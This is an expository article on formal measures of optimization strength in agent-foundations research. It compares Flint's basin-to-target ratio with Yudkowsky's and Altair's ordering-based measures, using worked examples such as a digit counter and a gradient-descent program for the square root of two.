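# Measuring how strongly a system optimizes: basin size, target size and tolerated perturbations

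## Optimizing systems, basins and target sets

An optimizing system is one that moves from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of end states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Examples include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, a seed growing into a tree and a computer program closing in on the solution of an equation. Alex Flint proposed the term in a 2020 essay, *The Ground of Optimization*. It belongs to agent foundations, a field of AI alignment research in which researchers look for exact accounts of notions such as agent, goal and optimization. One optimizing system may reach its end states from more starting states than another, end in a smaller set, withstand larger disturbances or arrive sooner. Researchers can try to turn each of these differences into a measure of how strongly a system optimizes.

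The field has not settled on a formal definition of an optimizing system. According to *Defining optimization*, a reference page for researchers in agent foundations, people tend to feel that they know an optimizing system when they see one but have trouble defining it. A definition matters in this field because the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimize their surroundings strongly. Workable methods for detecting optimization might also let researchers calculate its strength, robustness and target. Flint's proposal stays close to dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time under a fixed rule, and takes most of its terms from it.

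### States, trajectories and basins

According to Math Insight's *Dynamical system definition*, a dynamical system consists of a state space, a set of times, and a rule that takes a starting state and a time and returns the state at that time. A state describes the system at one moment, in enough detail to determine what happens next. For a ball in a valley, position alone is not enough, because a ball halfway up the slope may be rolling up or down, so the state must also include velocity. The state space is the set of all states the modelled system could be in. Flint calls states "configurations".

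An invented system with ten states illustrates the other terms. A counter displays one digit from 0 to 9. Its rule of motion is that every second a digit from 1 to 4 drops by one, a digit from 5 to 8 rises by one, and 0 and 9 stay the same. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from one start, such as 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and so on. An attractor is a set of states towards which the system tends from many starts, and this counter has one at 0 and another at 9. The basin of attraction of 0, or basin for short, is the set of all states from which the counter reaches 0 if nothing interferes, which here are the digits 0 to 4.

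The target set is the set of states towards which the system tends to evolve, and Flint treats the term as a synonym for "attractor". An observer still has some choice about which states to include. For the same counter, the basin is half of the state space if the target is 0 alone, and all of it if the target includes both 0 and 9.

A perturbation is a change to the state or the rule of motion that comes from outside the modelled dynamics. If someone resets the counter from 2 to 4, it still runs down to 0, so it tolerates that perturbation. It doesn't tolerate a reset from 2 to 5, which sends it up to 9. Rewiring the counter so that it counts up from 4 instead of down would be a perturbation of the rule.

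A measure is a rule that assigns a size to sets of states. The simplest measure counts the states, which gives the basin of 0 a size of five and the target a size of one. On a line the usual measure is length, and in higher dimensions it is area or volume. A probability distribution can also be a measure. If someone sets the counter by rolling an ordinary die, four of the six faces fall in the basin of 0, so the basin's size is two thirds, compared with half of all states when counting.

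Mathematicians have disagreed about what an attractor is. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared the definitions then in use and proposed another, based on measure. He defines an attractor as a closed set of states that meets two conditions. First, the set of starting states whose trajectories approach it must have a size greater than zero, so that a starting state picked at random has some chance of ending up there. A single point on a line, for example, has size zero, and a random draw from the line will almost never hit it. Second, no smaller closed set may attract the same starting states, give or take a set of size zero, so every part of the attractor is needed. Milnor remarks that it hardly matters which of the ordinary measures one picks for this purpose, since he mostly needs to tell zero from more than zero. The choice does matter for measuring the degree of optimization,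 which requires the sizes themselves.

Milnor also left out a condition that many others had included, that states close to the attractor should stay close to it. In one of his examples, a point moves round a circle, advancing at each step by 1 − cos θ, where θ is its current angle. It rests only at angle 0. After a slight nudge backwards from there, it moves forward to 0 again, but after a slight nudge forwards, it has to travel round the entire circle to get back. Both recoveries satisfy Flint's definition, which requires only that the point return to its target, but the second is worse because it first takes the point far from the target.

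### Flint's definition and his three gradings

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so despite perturbations. He applies this definition to whole physical systems and does not assume that some part of them does the optimizing. One of his examples is a sealed building site with its workers, food, materials and blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day, and the site still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. If someone scrambles the atoms so thoroughly that no workers remain, the site has left the basin. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and they do not return to any particular arrangement.

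A capped bottle of water also fails the definition. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had used the bottle cap as a test case against earlier definitions, because a cap keeps the water molecules within a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy. Flint replies that the basin and the target set are the same here, since both consist of the arrangements with all the water inside, and that a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The mathematics of attractors alone would not exclude such a case. Milnor notes that an attractor of positive size need not attract anything beyond itself, such as a circle that turns at each step by an irrational fraction of a full turn. The definition therefore adds a requirement about size to the idea of an attractor, which is that the target set must be smaller than the basin.

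One reader objected that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing, because a perturbed system is either still in the basin, and so reaches the target by definition, or outside it. This is right for a single push to the state, as the counter shows. But the words do add something when the perturbation changes something that the model's state leaves out. For example, a ball's position and velocity do not include whether somebody has put a barrier across the slope.

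Flint offers three ways to grade optimizing systems. Robustness is how many dimensions one can perturb the system along, and how far along each, while it still tends towards its target. A self-driving car can cope with being moved to another spot on the road but not with changes to the memory that holds its critical code. Duality is the extent to which one can divide the system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, which is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set, as altering a few memory registers would do for the robot. A commenter on the essay proposed grading performance by how quickly a system reaches its target as well as by its robustness.

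Flint compares two systems mainly by their robustness. The first is a ball in a valley. The ball still comes to rest at the bottom if someone moves it elsewhere on the slope or changes its velocity, but a barrier across the slope stops it. The second system adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and the robot can carry the ball over the barrier. Flint places the two systems on a continuous scale. He says the ball alone optimizes weakly and the ball with the robot optimizes more strongly, because the second system overcomes a much wider variety of obstacles.

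With or without the robot, the system has the same target set (the ball at the bottom of the valley) and, as Flint describes it, the same basin (all the places in the valley where one could put the ball). A score that used only the sizes of those two sets would therefore rank the two systems as equals. To reflect the robot's contribution, one has to either enlarge the state space to include barriers and other obstacles or grade tolerance of perturbations separately. The robot makes the system stronger against changes to the ball and its surroundings, but Flint points out that the system also becomes more fragile, because it now depends on the robot. A single flipped bit in critical memory may disable the robot or reverse its goal so that it works to put the ball at the highest point, whereas hardly any microscopic change will keep a bare ball from rolling down.

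Flint is much less specific about size. He requires the target set to be small relative to the basin but gives no formula for the size of either. He compares the two informally when he discusses the universe as a whole, which drifts towards maximum entropy, the state of greatest disorder. He counts it as at best an extremely weak optimizing system because nearly all possible configurations are already at or near that maximum, so the target set fills almost the entire basin.

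One commenter asked whether a system would still qualify if its target set had just one state fewer than the whole state space, and whether to compute a ratio of measures. Another complained that the essay gave no criteria for how large the target set and basin should be. Flint agreed in the discussion that the size of the target relative to the basin could serve as the degree of optimization, but he did not say how to measure the sets. If the degree is the logarithm of that ratio, a rock lying still in a box would score zero, because its target set and basin are the same.

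*Defining optimization* treats any system with an attractor as an optimizer, however simple, and describes the more interesting optimizers as the ones people call agents. This broad definition makes it easier to test a measure of optimization, because researchers can use a very simple system and calculate every quantity exactly.

### The running example: the square root of two

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It looks for the minimum of the function (x² − 2)², which is zero at x = √2 and at x = −√2 and positive everywhere else. The program uses gradient descent: it computes the slope of the function at its current estimate, moves the estimate a short way downhill, and repeats. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.01, each step replaces x by

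x − 0.01 · 4x(x² − 2) = 1.08x − 0.04x³.

This is a dynamical system whose state is one number, whose state space is the real line and whose rule of motion is the formula. Starting from 1, the estimates are 1.04, 1.078, 1.114 and so on up towards 1.414. Flint highlights what happens if someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running. If they change it to 3, the next two steps give 2.16 and 1.93, and the program goes on to the same answer.

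Each step multiplies x by 1.08 − 0.04x², and we can use this factor to find the basin. If x is nonzero, the step increases |x| when the factor's absolute value is above 1 and decreases |x| when it is below 1.

| Distance of x from 0 | Factor | Effect of one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to √2 ≈ 1.41 | between 1 and 1.08 | keeps its sign, moves away from 0 |
| √2 to √27 ≈ 5.20 | between 0 and 1 | keeps its sign, moves towards 0 |
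| √27 to √52 ≈ 7.21 | between −1 and 0 | changes sign, moves towards 0 |
| above √52 | below −1 | changes sign, moves away from 0 |

If the estimate starts beyond √52, each step overshoots by more than the last. Starting from 8, for example, it moves to −11.84, then to about 54, then to about −6,100. If it starts at exactly √52, it alternates between about 7.21 and −7.21 forever. If it starts between √27 and √52, it changes sign with each step and gets closer to 0 until its distance from 0 falls below √27. After that, its sign stays the same. The next step brings it within 2.16 of 0, and it then approaches √2 or −√2 from one side.

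Some starts with |x| below √52 never lead to either root. The slope is zero at 0, so a program that starts there stays there. The program reaches 0 in one step from √27 or −√27, and in two or more steps from some other starts. There are infinitely many such starts, but their total length is zero, and in that sense the program converges to a root from almost every start in this range.

Two papers on gradient descent with a fixed step agree with this result. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies the same problem on another scale, using the function (x² − 1)²/4. For a step size a below 1, he shows that the two minima attract every start with |x| between 0 and √(1 + 2/a), and that the first step changes the sign of x beyond √(1 + 1/a). Setting a = 0.08 and multiplying by √2 to return to the present scale gives √52 and √27. His claim about every start overlooks the points that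 land on 0. Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, follow a scaled version of the error, which in this example equals 0.04(x² − 2). They prove that it tends to zero from almost every starting value between −0.08 and 2 and grows without limit from values outside that range. It equals 2 when x² = 52, which matches Hofmann's outer limit.

Flint instead takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, with √2 as the single target. This cannot be right with a fixed step. For a small step of size s, the limit is √(2 + 1/(2s)), which is finite for every s above zero. His printed program uses a step of 0.001, which moves the limit out to √502, or about 22.4, so it would not recover if someone overwrote the estimate with 1,000. Most negative starts within the limit also lead to −√2, which is not in his target set.

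If the target is +√2 alone and the step is 0.01, the basin includes some negative starting points and excludes some positive ones below 7.21, because a step can change the sign. Hofmann describes the basins of +√2 and −√2 as "not separated by sign". A start at 6 goes to −2.16 in one step and ends at −√2, while a start at −6 goes to 2.16 and ends at +√2. A start at 7 changes sign twice, going to −6.16 and then 2.70, and also ends at +√2.

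The basin of +√2 consists of one long interval, from 0 to 5.20, and an infinite series of shorter ones further out that alternate between the two sides of zero. The first three run from −6.79 to −5.20, from 6.79 to 7.13 and from −7.20 to −7.13. Their lengths are 1.60, 0.34 and 0.07, and each later interval is about a fifth as long as the one before it.

The total length of the basin of +√2 can be found by symmetry, without summing. Changing the sign of x in the rule changes the sign of the result, so the basin of −√2 is the mirror image of the basin of +√2 and has the same length. Apart from a set of points with total length zero, the two basins together fill the interval from −√52 to √52, which is 14.42 long. The basin of +√2 therefore has length √52, or 7.21, of which 1.66 lies below zero.

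## The ratio of basin size to target size

Flint's informal comparison of target size with basin size becomes a formula once someone has chosen a measure μ. If B is the basin and T is the target set, the basin-to-target ratio in bits is

log₂(μ(B) / μ(T)).

Each additional bit means that the target fills half as much of its basin. A target that fills half of its basin gives a ratio of 1 bit, a quarter gives 2 bits, and one part in 1,024 gives 10 bits. In the counter with ten digits, five digits lead to 0, so the ratio for the target 0 is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the target includes both 0 and 9, the basin and the target both double, so the ratio stays at 2.32 bits. The logarithm also makes the ratio additive for unconnected systems. Two unconnected counters have 25 joint starting states that lead both counters to 0, and log₂ 25 is 4.64 bits, twice the ratio for one counter.

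The ratio also has a meaning in information theory, where entropy measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. For N equally likely states, the entropy is log₂ N bits. If we know only that the counter started in the basin of 0, our uncertainty about its state is log₂ 5 bits, and it falls to zero once the counter has settled. In general, a uniform distribution over the basin has entropy log₂ μ(B), and a uniform distribution over the target has entropy log₂ μ(T). A system that turns the uniform distribution over the basin into the one over the target therefore reduces entropy by the basin-to-target ratio in bits, log₂(μ(B)/μ(T)).

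Real systems may not spread evenly over their targets. Suppose someone rewires the counter so that seven digits lead to 0 and three lead to 9. With both as targets, the ratio is still log₂(10/2) = 2.32 bits. But if the starting digit is chosen uniformly, the counter now ends at 0 with probability 0.7 and at 9 with probability 0.3, so the entropy falls from 3.32 bits to 0.88, a drop of 2.44 bits. The uniform distribution has the most entropy of any distribution over a set, so the ratio is the smallest possible drop in entropy, from a uniform start, once every start in the basin has reached the target.

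One commenter on Flint's essay objected that no closed physical system can behave like this, because the second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already addressed this point in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). In his example, an operation sets a switch to 1 when its initial setting is unknown. This removes one bit of entropy from the switch, but the operation must release at least as much elsewhere, for instance as a photon of waste heat. Total entropy does not fall, but the entropy of the part that people care about does. The basin and target must therefore be sets of states of the variables of interest, such as the digit on a display. If they were instead defined over every particle of a closed system, then in classical mechanics the set of possible states would keep the same volume and no basin would shrink.

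### Yudkowsky's and Altair's measures

The same essay presents an older measure of optimization, which Yudkowsky had first described earlier that year in *Optimization* (2008). It starts from a preference ordering, a ranking of all possible outcomes from worst to best. One takes the outcome that a process achieved, finds the share of all outcomes that are at least as good, and converts this share into bits:

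log₂(size of the set of all outcomes / size of the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates this with a process that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. A process that scores 20 bits has hit a target that contains about one in a million of the possible outcomes. If some outcomes are more likely than others by default, one can use their default probabilities instead of counting them.

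Yudkowsky interprets the score as a measure of surprise. The higher the score, the less likely so good a result would be if nothing were optimizing, so a high score is evidence that something is. A commenter pointed out that this inference also depends on what score an optimizer would have reached. If any optimizer that might be present would have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that none is present, even though a result that good arises by chance only once in 1,024 times.

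Alex Altair builds on this measure in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). He starts with an ordering of states and a probability distribution over them. For a state x, let pₓ be the total probability of all states ranked at least as high as x. The absolute optimization of x is log₂(1/pₓ), which is Yudkowsky's measure applied to a state. The relative optimization of a move from x to y is the absolute optimization of y minus that of x, or log₂(pₓ/p_y). It is positive if y ranks higher than x, negative if y ranks lower, and zero if they rank equally.

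Altair works through an example with three fair coins, where more heads are better. The eight possible results fall into four ranks.

| Number of heads | Share of results at least as good | Absolute optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/8 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |
| 2 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

If someone starts with three tails and turns the coins over one at a time, the moves score 0.19, 0.81 and 2 bits. The action is the same each time, but the last move scores about ten times as much as the first because only one of the eight possible results is as good as three heads.

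Altair is unsure about the zero point of absolute optimization. The state in the middle of the ordering scores one bit, so a system that lands on a state at random has an even chance of scoring at least one bit. With a continuous range of states and no ties, the average score of a random draw is 1.44 bits. He expects relative optimization to be more useful, and compares absolute optimization to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points.

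The counter shows how these measures differ from the basin-to-target ratio. Suppose lower digits are better, all ten digits have equal weight, and the counter runs from 3 down to 0.

| Measure | What it needs as input | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin-to-target ratio | a basin, a target set and a measure | a system | log₂(5/1) = 2.32 bits |
| Yudkowsky's measure, or absolute optimization | an ordering, a measure or distribution, and a final state | an outcome | log₂(10/1) = 3.32 bits |
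| Relative optimization | an ordering, a distribution, a starting state and a final state | a change of state | log₂(4/1) = 2 bits |

Yudkowsky's measure compares the final 0 with all ten digits, including the five from which the counter cannot reach 0. Relative optimization compares it only with the four digits at least as good as the starting digit, 3. If the counter starts at 4 instead, relative optimization becomes log₂(5/1) and agrees with the basin-to-target ratio, because 4 is the worst digit in the basin and every digit outside the basin is worse.

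The measures differ more when the counter starts at 8. It then rises to 9, the worst digit, so Yudkowsky's measure gives 0 bits and relative optimization gives log₂(9/10), or −0.15 bits. The ratio for the target 9 is still 2.32 bits, because it depends only on how strongly the system narrows its range of states, not on whether anyone prefers the result.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that measures based on an ordering also require choosing when to measure. One second after starting from 3, the counter displays 2 and Yudkowsky's measure gives 1.74 bits; two seconds later, the measure gives 3.32 bits. The ratio avoids this choice because a basin is defined by where each trajectory ends.

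None of these measures accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find, but only slightly better than the human one, is nothing to fear. The problem also affects gambles. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10. A process that always achieves the middle one scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another process that achieves the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time averages 0.79 bits, although its results are worth only 5 on average. Ranking the outcomes is not enough to compare these two processes, and averaging the bits favours the one with the lower average worth.

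*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, lists six formal requirements for a measure that takes worth into account. Two of them are that a higher expected utility (the average worth, weighted by probability) always gives a higher score, and that the score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its outcomes. Yudkowsky's measure meets the second of these but fails the first, as the example shows. The sequel proves that any measure meeting all six requirements is expected utility, shifted and rescaled, so it is hard to see what such a measure would add.

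Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging requirement. His measure is the size of the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would produce a result at least as good on average. Size here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the default distribution is uniform over the basin, and states are worth 1 inside the target and 0 outside, then the smallest disturbance that guarantees a worth of 1 is to confine the uniform distribution to the target. Its size is log₂(μ(B)/μ(T)), the logarithm of the basin-to-target ratio.

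### Tolerance and dimension

In a continuous state space, the ratio requires one more decision. Consider the square-root program with a step size of 0.01 and +√2 as its only target. The basin has length √52, or about 7.21, but a single point has length zero, so the ratio is infinite. Every system that converges to a single point from a basin of positive length gets the same score, which makes the ratio useless for comparing them. To get a finite number, one has to choose a tolerance, the distance from √2 within which an estimate counts as correct. With a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) on either side, the target is an interval of length 2⁻¹⁹, and the ratio is

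log₂(7.21 / 2⁻¹⁹) ≈ 21.9 bits.

Halving the tolerance adds one bit, although the program is unchanged. Flint's code provides a natural choice of tolerance, because it stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in absolute value. Near √2 the slope is about 16 times the distance from the root, so the program stops within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it. With that tolerance the ratio rises to 32.4 bits. Computer arithmetic sets an upper limit of about 54.9 bits, reached when the target is as narrow as the gap between neighbouring numbers near √2, which is 2⁻⁵² in the usual 64-bit format.

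Comparisons between systems are more stable than the scores. Reducing Flint's step from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the system slower to reach the target but enlarges the basin from √52 to √502. The version with the smaller step scores 1.64 bits more at any tolerance the two versions share, because both targets are single points on a line and the length of the target cancels out.

Measures based on an ordering have a milder form of the same problem. Altair told a commenter that his measure can handle outcomes with probability zero because it uses all the probability on one side of a state, which is usually positive. With a uniform distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, only the best number gets an infinite score, and he thinks it should, because hitting it exactly would be infinitely surprising. But an exact solution to an optimization problem is usually the best possible state, so these measures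 need a tolerance there too. They also need a probability distribution if the outcomes are the whole real line, measured by length. Without one, the set of all outcomes has infinite length, and every estimate gets an infinite score if estimates are ranked by how close (x² − 2)² is to zero.

The number of variables can affect the ratio more than the tolerance does. Suppose a system has n variables and its target has the same shape as its basin but is k times smaller in every direction. The volume of the target is smaller by a factor of kⁿ, so the ratio in bits is n · log₂ k. A system that halves the range of each of twenty variables scores 20 bits. A system with one variable has to narrow its range by a factor of about a million to get the same score.

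A billiard table can have a very high ratio, even though Flint does not count it as an optimizing system. Friction brings all the balls to rest somewhere. If the state includes velocities, "all balls at rest" is a small target that the table reaches from any start and after any push that leaves the balls on the table. Fifteen balls moving in two dimensions have thirty velocity components. If the target confines each component to a thousandth of its original range, the ratio is 30 · log₂ 1,000, or 299 bits, nearly fourteen times the score of the square-root program.

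Dividing by the number of variables would remove this advantage. The billiard table's velocities would then score 10 bits each, less than half as much as the program's one variable. But the ratio would no longer be additive. Ten separate copies of the square-root program have ten times the total score of one copy, but the same average score. The total is the right measure of how much narrowing takes place altogether, and the average is the right measure of how tightly the system controls a typical variable.

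Some targets have fewer dimensions than the space around them. A marble in a long, level gutter can come to rest anywhere along the line at the bottom. If we consider only the marble's horizontal position, the basin is an area and the target is a line, so halving the tolerance adds one bit instead of the two it would add for a point target. In general it adds n − d bits, where n is the dimension of the state space and d is the dimension of the target. Comparisons between systems therefore depend on the tolerance if n − d differs between them.

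### Preserved states and equilibrium

The basin and target of Flint's capped bottle are the same set, so their ratio is 1, which is 0 bits on a log₂ scale, as he wanted. One commenter objected that the result depends on Flint's choice of basin, which could just as well have included arrangements with water outside the bottle. But if the basin is defined as all the states that lead to the target, the system determines what it contains. With an ordinary cap, a molecule outside the bottle stays outside, so those arrangements are not in the basin.

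The commenter also imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out, on a bottle in a sealed room. Every arrangement would then lead to the target. If the inside of the bottle were a thousandth of the total space, the ratio would be about 10 bits for each molecule. The water's entropy would fall by a corresponding amount, so a real cap like this would need a source of power.

The ratio also matches Flint's view of the universe. If states close to maximum entropy made up 99.9 percent of all configurations, the universe's drift towards them would score only log₂(1/0.999), or 0.0014 bits, and the true share is far closer to 100 percent. Every system takes its entire basin to its target by definition, so getting nearly everything into the target can't distinguish strong optimizers, although the same commenter thought it should. On this measure, a system is a stronger optimizer if its target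 is smaller relative to its basin.

A score of zero seems less appropriate for a system that works hard to keep things as they are. One reader of Flint's essay described a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which has no goal for the set once someone has disturbed it. As with the bottle, the target is the same as the basin, so the score is zero. Yudkowsky's measure would give this AI a high score, since very few arrangements of the pieces are as good as the right one. But it would also give the bottle cap a high score, about 10 bits per molecule if the bottle again takes up a thousandth of the space, which is the result Filan's example was meant to rule out.

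Including threats in the state can distinguish the AI from the cap. Suppose the AI turns away people who approach the board. The basin then contains states in which someone is walking towards the pieces, while the target contains only states in which the pieces are in place and nobody is near. The ratio is therefore above zero for the AI, but the cap's ratio does not increase if the cap does nothing about approaching threats.

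### One-shot solvers and unlimited goals

Another reader objected that Flint's definition leaves out programs that solve a problem in one go. Such a program might take a convex (bowl-shaped) function, work out a formula for its slope, and solve directly for the point where the slope is zero. The program starts with a problem and ends with an answer, but the set of problems does not contain the set of answers, so there is no larger basin around a smaller target.

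A second reader replied that the state should be the contents of the memory register where the program writes its answer. The register can hold anything at first and always ends up holding the solution, so a 64-bit register gives a ratio of 64 bits. The objector pointed out that, by the same argument, every deterministic program that produces an output is an optimizer, and the second reader accepted this. A program that always writes the number 7 also scores 64 bits. The objector still wanted a definition that captures the much stronger sense in which the solver optimizes.

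Including the problem in the state helps distinguish a solver from a program that always writes 7. If a state consists of a problem and the contents of the register, the target can be the set of problems paired with their correct answers. This target is a subset of all possible pairs, and the solver still scores 64 bits. The program that always writes 7 misses this target for every problem with a different answer. The ratio alone cannot distinguish the two programs, because the second also narrows the pairs to a target of its own, in which every problem is paired with 7. Specifying the target before looking at what each program does distinguishes them.

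Goals without an upper limit cause a different problem, because the system never settles. Flint mentions a person working to make money, for whom a higher bank balance is always better, and one of his readers gives the example of travelling as fast as possible. Any balance or speed can serve as a threshold, but a higher threshold makes the target smaller, so the ratio depends on the threshold.

An ordering handles such goals better. For example, a counter might go up by one every second forever, with higher numbers being better. If the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, then 0 has probability one half, 1 has one quarter, and so on. The probability of a number at least as high as n is then 1/2ⁿ, so the absolute optimization of n is n bits. The counter's absolute optimization therefore grows by one bit every second, without limit.

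In the discussion of his essay, Flint accepted that a version based on preferences might be possible. He wanted its degree of optimization to be zero if all states are equally good, and he was looking for a way to handle preferences for higher entropy, which would otherwise make every physical system an optimizer. Altair's relative optimization meets the first condition, since moves between states of equal rank score zero. It also gives a low score when states are ranked by entropy, because a move from a highly ordered state to a typical disordered one goes from near the bottom of the ordering to around the middle, which scores about one bit.

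### Targets chosen after the fact

Any measure of this kind can be cheated by watching what a system does and then declaring the result its target. Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin tosses that land in an irregular sequence. Each exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so if an observer decides afterwards that a mind wanted this one, the mind scores 30 bits. Altair acknowledges that one can do the same in his framework by declaring the path a system followed to be the ordering.

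The basin-to-target ratio partly protects against choosing the target after seeing where the system stopped, because shrinking the target also shrinks the basin. An observer who sees the original counter stop at 0 and names 0 as its target gets 2.32 bits, the same as for 0 and 9 together. Yudkowsky's measure would rise from 2.32 bits, if 0 and 9 tie for best, to 3.32 bits, if 0 alone is best. The protection is incomplete when basins differ in size. In the rewired version, seven digits lead to 0, so an observer who sees it stop there can claim log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. Observers can also choose which variables to include in the state after seeing which ones settled.

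Yudkowsky's own remedy is to count the length of the goal's description. Suppose a message states what a mind wants and how powerful it is, then describes what happens. The statement is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. For the 30 tosses, naming the sequence as the goal takes about 30 bits, as many as reporting the tosses themselves, so nothing is gained. He also recommends using part of the evidence to infer the goal and the rest to test it. In a reply to a commenter on *Optimization*, he adds that this usually works because most things people find it useful to call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone observes them.

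The square-root program passes this test if it runs more than once from different starts. An observer has to describe its goal, a positive number whose square is 2, only once. If the starts are spread evenly over the basin and a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰ is good enough, that description saves about 21.9 bits on every run, because the observer doesn't have to report where in the basin the estimate ended up.

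## How the result depends on the state space and its measure

Besides the tolerance, the square-root program's score of 21.9 bits depends on which variables belong to the state and how we measure the size of a set of states. An observer can give the same dynamics almost any score by changing either choice.

### Extra variables

One commenter on Flint's essay showed how to raise a score by adding variables that do nothing useful. Suppose the square-root program also has k one-bit registers, which it sets to zero at every step and never reads. The registers can start in any of 2ᵏ settings and all end at zero, so the basin becomes 2ᵏ times as large while the target stays the same size. This raises the score by k bits. With 64 such registers, the program scores 85.9 bits instead of 21.9, but its estimates of √2 are no better. Registers that the program left alone would not change the score, because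 they would enlarge the basin and the target by the same factor.

The extra bits correspond to a real reduction in entropy, because clearing a register with unknown contents removes one bit of entropy from it, as with Yudkowsky's switch. But this reduction is unrelated to finding square roots. The commenter gave a simpler example, a program that repeatedly sets one variable to 0. It scores 8 bits if the variable has 8 bits and 64 if it has 64, although the task is hardly more difficult.

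Describing one fact twice in the state has the same effect. Suppose the ten-digit counter has an extra display that copies the original every second. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 50 lead to 0 on both displays, because the extra display can start at any digit. The ratio rises from 2.32 to 5.64 bits.

One could leave out every variable whose starting value doesn't affect the others. This rule removes the idle registers and the second display, but it also removes the answer register of the one-shot solver, and the solver's 64 bits come entirely from overwriting whatever that register held before. The commenter suggested using Occam's razor to pick the simplest adequate state space, but expected the result to depend on the observer's prior assumptions even then.

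### Changes of coordinate

Even when the variables are fixed, the score depends on how each one is scaled. The main interval of the square-root program runs from 0 to √27, and every start strictly between these values reaches √2 without changing sign. Measured by length, with a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰, the interval's ratio is log₂(5.196/2⁻¹⁹), or 21.4 bits.

Now suppose that x is the edge of a cube and the observer records the cube's volume, y = x³. The program's rule becomes

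y → y(1.08 − 0.04y^(2/3))³,

and every trajectory passes through the same states under new names. The interval now runs from 0 to 140.3, which is 27 times as long as before. Near √2, a small change in x changes y by 3x² = 6 times as much, so the target is only 6 times as long as before. The ratio is 27/6 = 4.5 times as large, which adds 2.2 bits.

Other scales have larger effects on the same basin and target.

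| Scale for measuring length | Ratio |
|---|---|
| x | 21.4 bits |
| x³ | 23.5 bits |
| log x | infinite |
| cube root of (x − √2) | 7.1 bits |

The logarithm makes the basin infinitely long because log x goes to minus infinity as x approaches 0. The cube root stretches the region around √2, which enlarges the target. A suitable scale can give the ratio any value above zero.

The result can also depend on which physical quantity is used to measure the states. Suppose a moving ball slows until its speed is less than a thousandth of the maximum. Measured by speed, the ratio of basin to target is about 10 bits. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so measured by energy, the target is a millionth of the range and the ratio is about 20 bits. Changing units, such as from metres to feet, doesn't affect the ratio because it multiplies the sizes of the basin and the target by the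 same number.

### Liouville's theorem and the entropy objection

Mechanics has a standard way to measure a set of states, which is its volume in phase space. Phase space has one axis for each position coordinate and one for the matching momentum. Under Liouville's theorem, if all the states in a region of phase space evolve for the same length of time in an isolated system that loses no energy to friction, the region they fill may change shape, but its volume stays the same.

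A set of identical carts rolls along a level track without friction. Their starting positions range from 0 to 1 metre and their velocities from 0 to 1 metre per second, so they fill a unit square on a graph of velocity against position. After one second, each cart has moved forward in proportion to its velocity, so the square has become a slanted parallelogram, whose area is still 1. Since momentum is mass times velocity, the area would also stay constant on a graph of momentum against position.

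It follows that no isolated mechanical system can have a basin-to-target ratio above 0 bits in phase-space volume. When all the states in the basin have reached the target, they fill a region inside it as large as the basin, so the target must be at least as large as the basin.

A ball in a valley comes to rest at the bottom from anywhere on the slope, so the volume of its possible states shrinks over time. This happens only because the model includes the ball's position and velocity but leaves out the molecules of the air and the ground, which receive the ball's energy through friction.

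The same reasoning applies to systems with discrete states. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, points out that the laws of physics are reversible, so two different microstates (complete descriptions of a system) can never lead to the same microstate. The counter breaks this rule, since 0 and 1 both lead to 0. A reversible counter would need something like a log of its starting digit. If the log starts blank, the five starting digits in the basin lead to five different end states, with 0 on the display and 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the log. The ratio is still 2.32 bits for the display alone, but 0 bits for the display and log together.

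Daniel C lists three ways in which an agent can reduce the entropy of one part of the world without reducing the total. It can release heat into its surroundings, take the entropy into its own memory (as the counter does with its log), or use information it already shares with the part it is changing. For example, suppose two displays show the same unknown digit, and a machine subtracts the first from the second. The second display now always shows 0, and adding the first digit back would undo the step. The pair still has ten possible states, but the second display has gone from ten possible states to one.

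Convergence can also appear when an observer groups states together. If a box holds 10,000 gas molecules and the observer records only how many are in the left half, that number soon settles between 4,800 and 5,200 wherever the molecules start, apart from rare fluctuations. That range contains 401 of the 10,001 possible numbers, a ratio of 4.64 bits. But it contains more than 99.99 percent of the ways to distribute the individual molecules between the two halves, so counting those gives less than 0.0001 bits. For this reason one commenter disagreed with Flint's view that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. The commenter argued that if one counts large-scale states, the universe is an extremely powerful optimizer, because it moves toward a single one, a thin gas at an even temperature.

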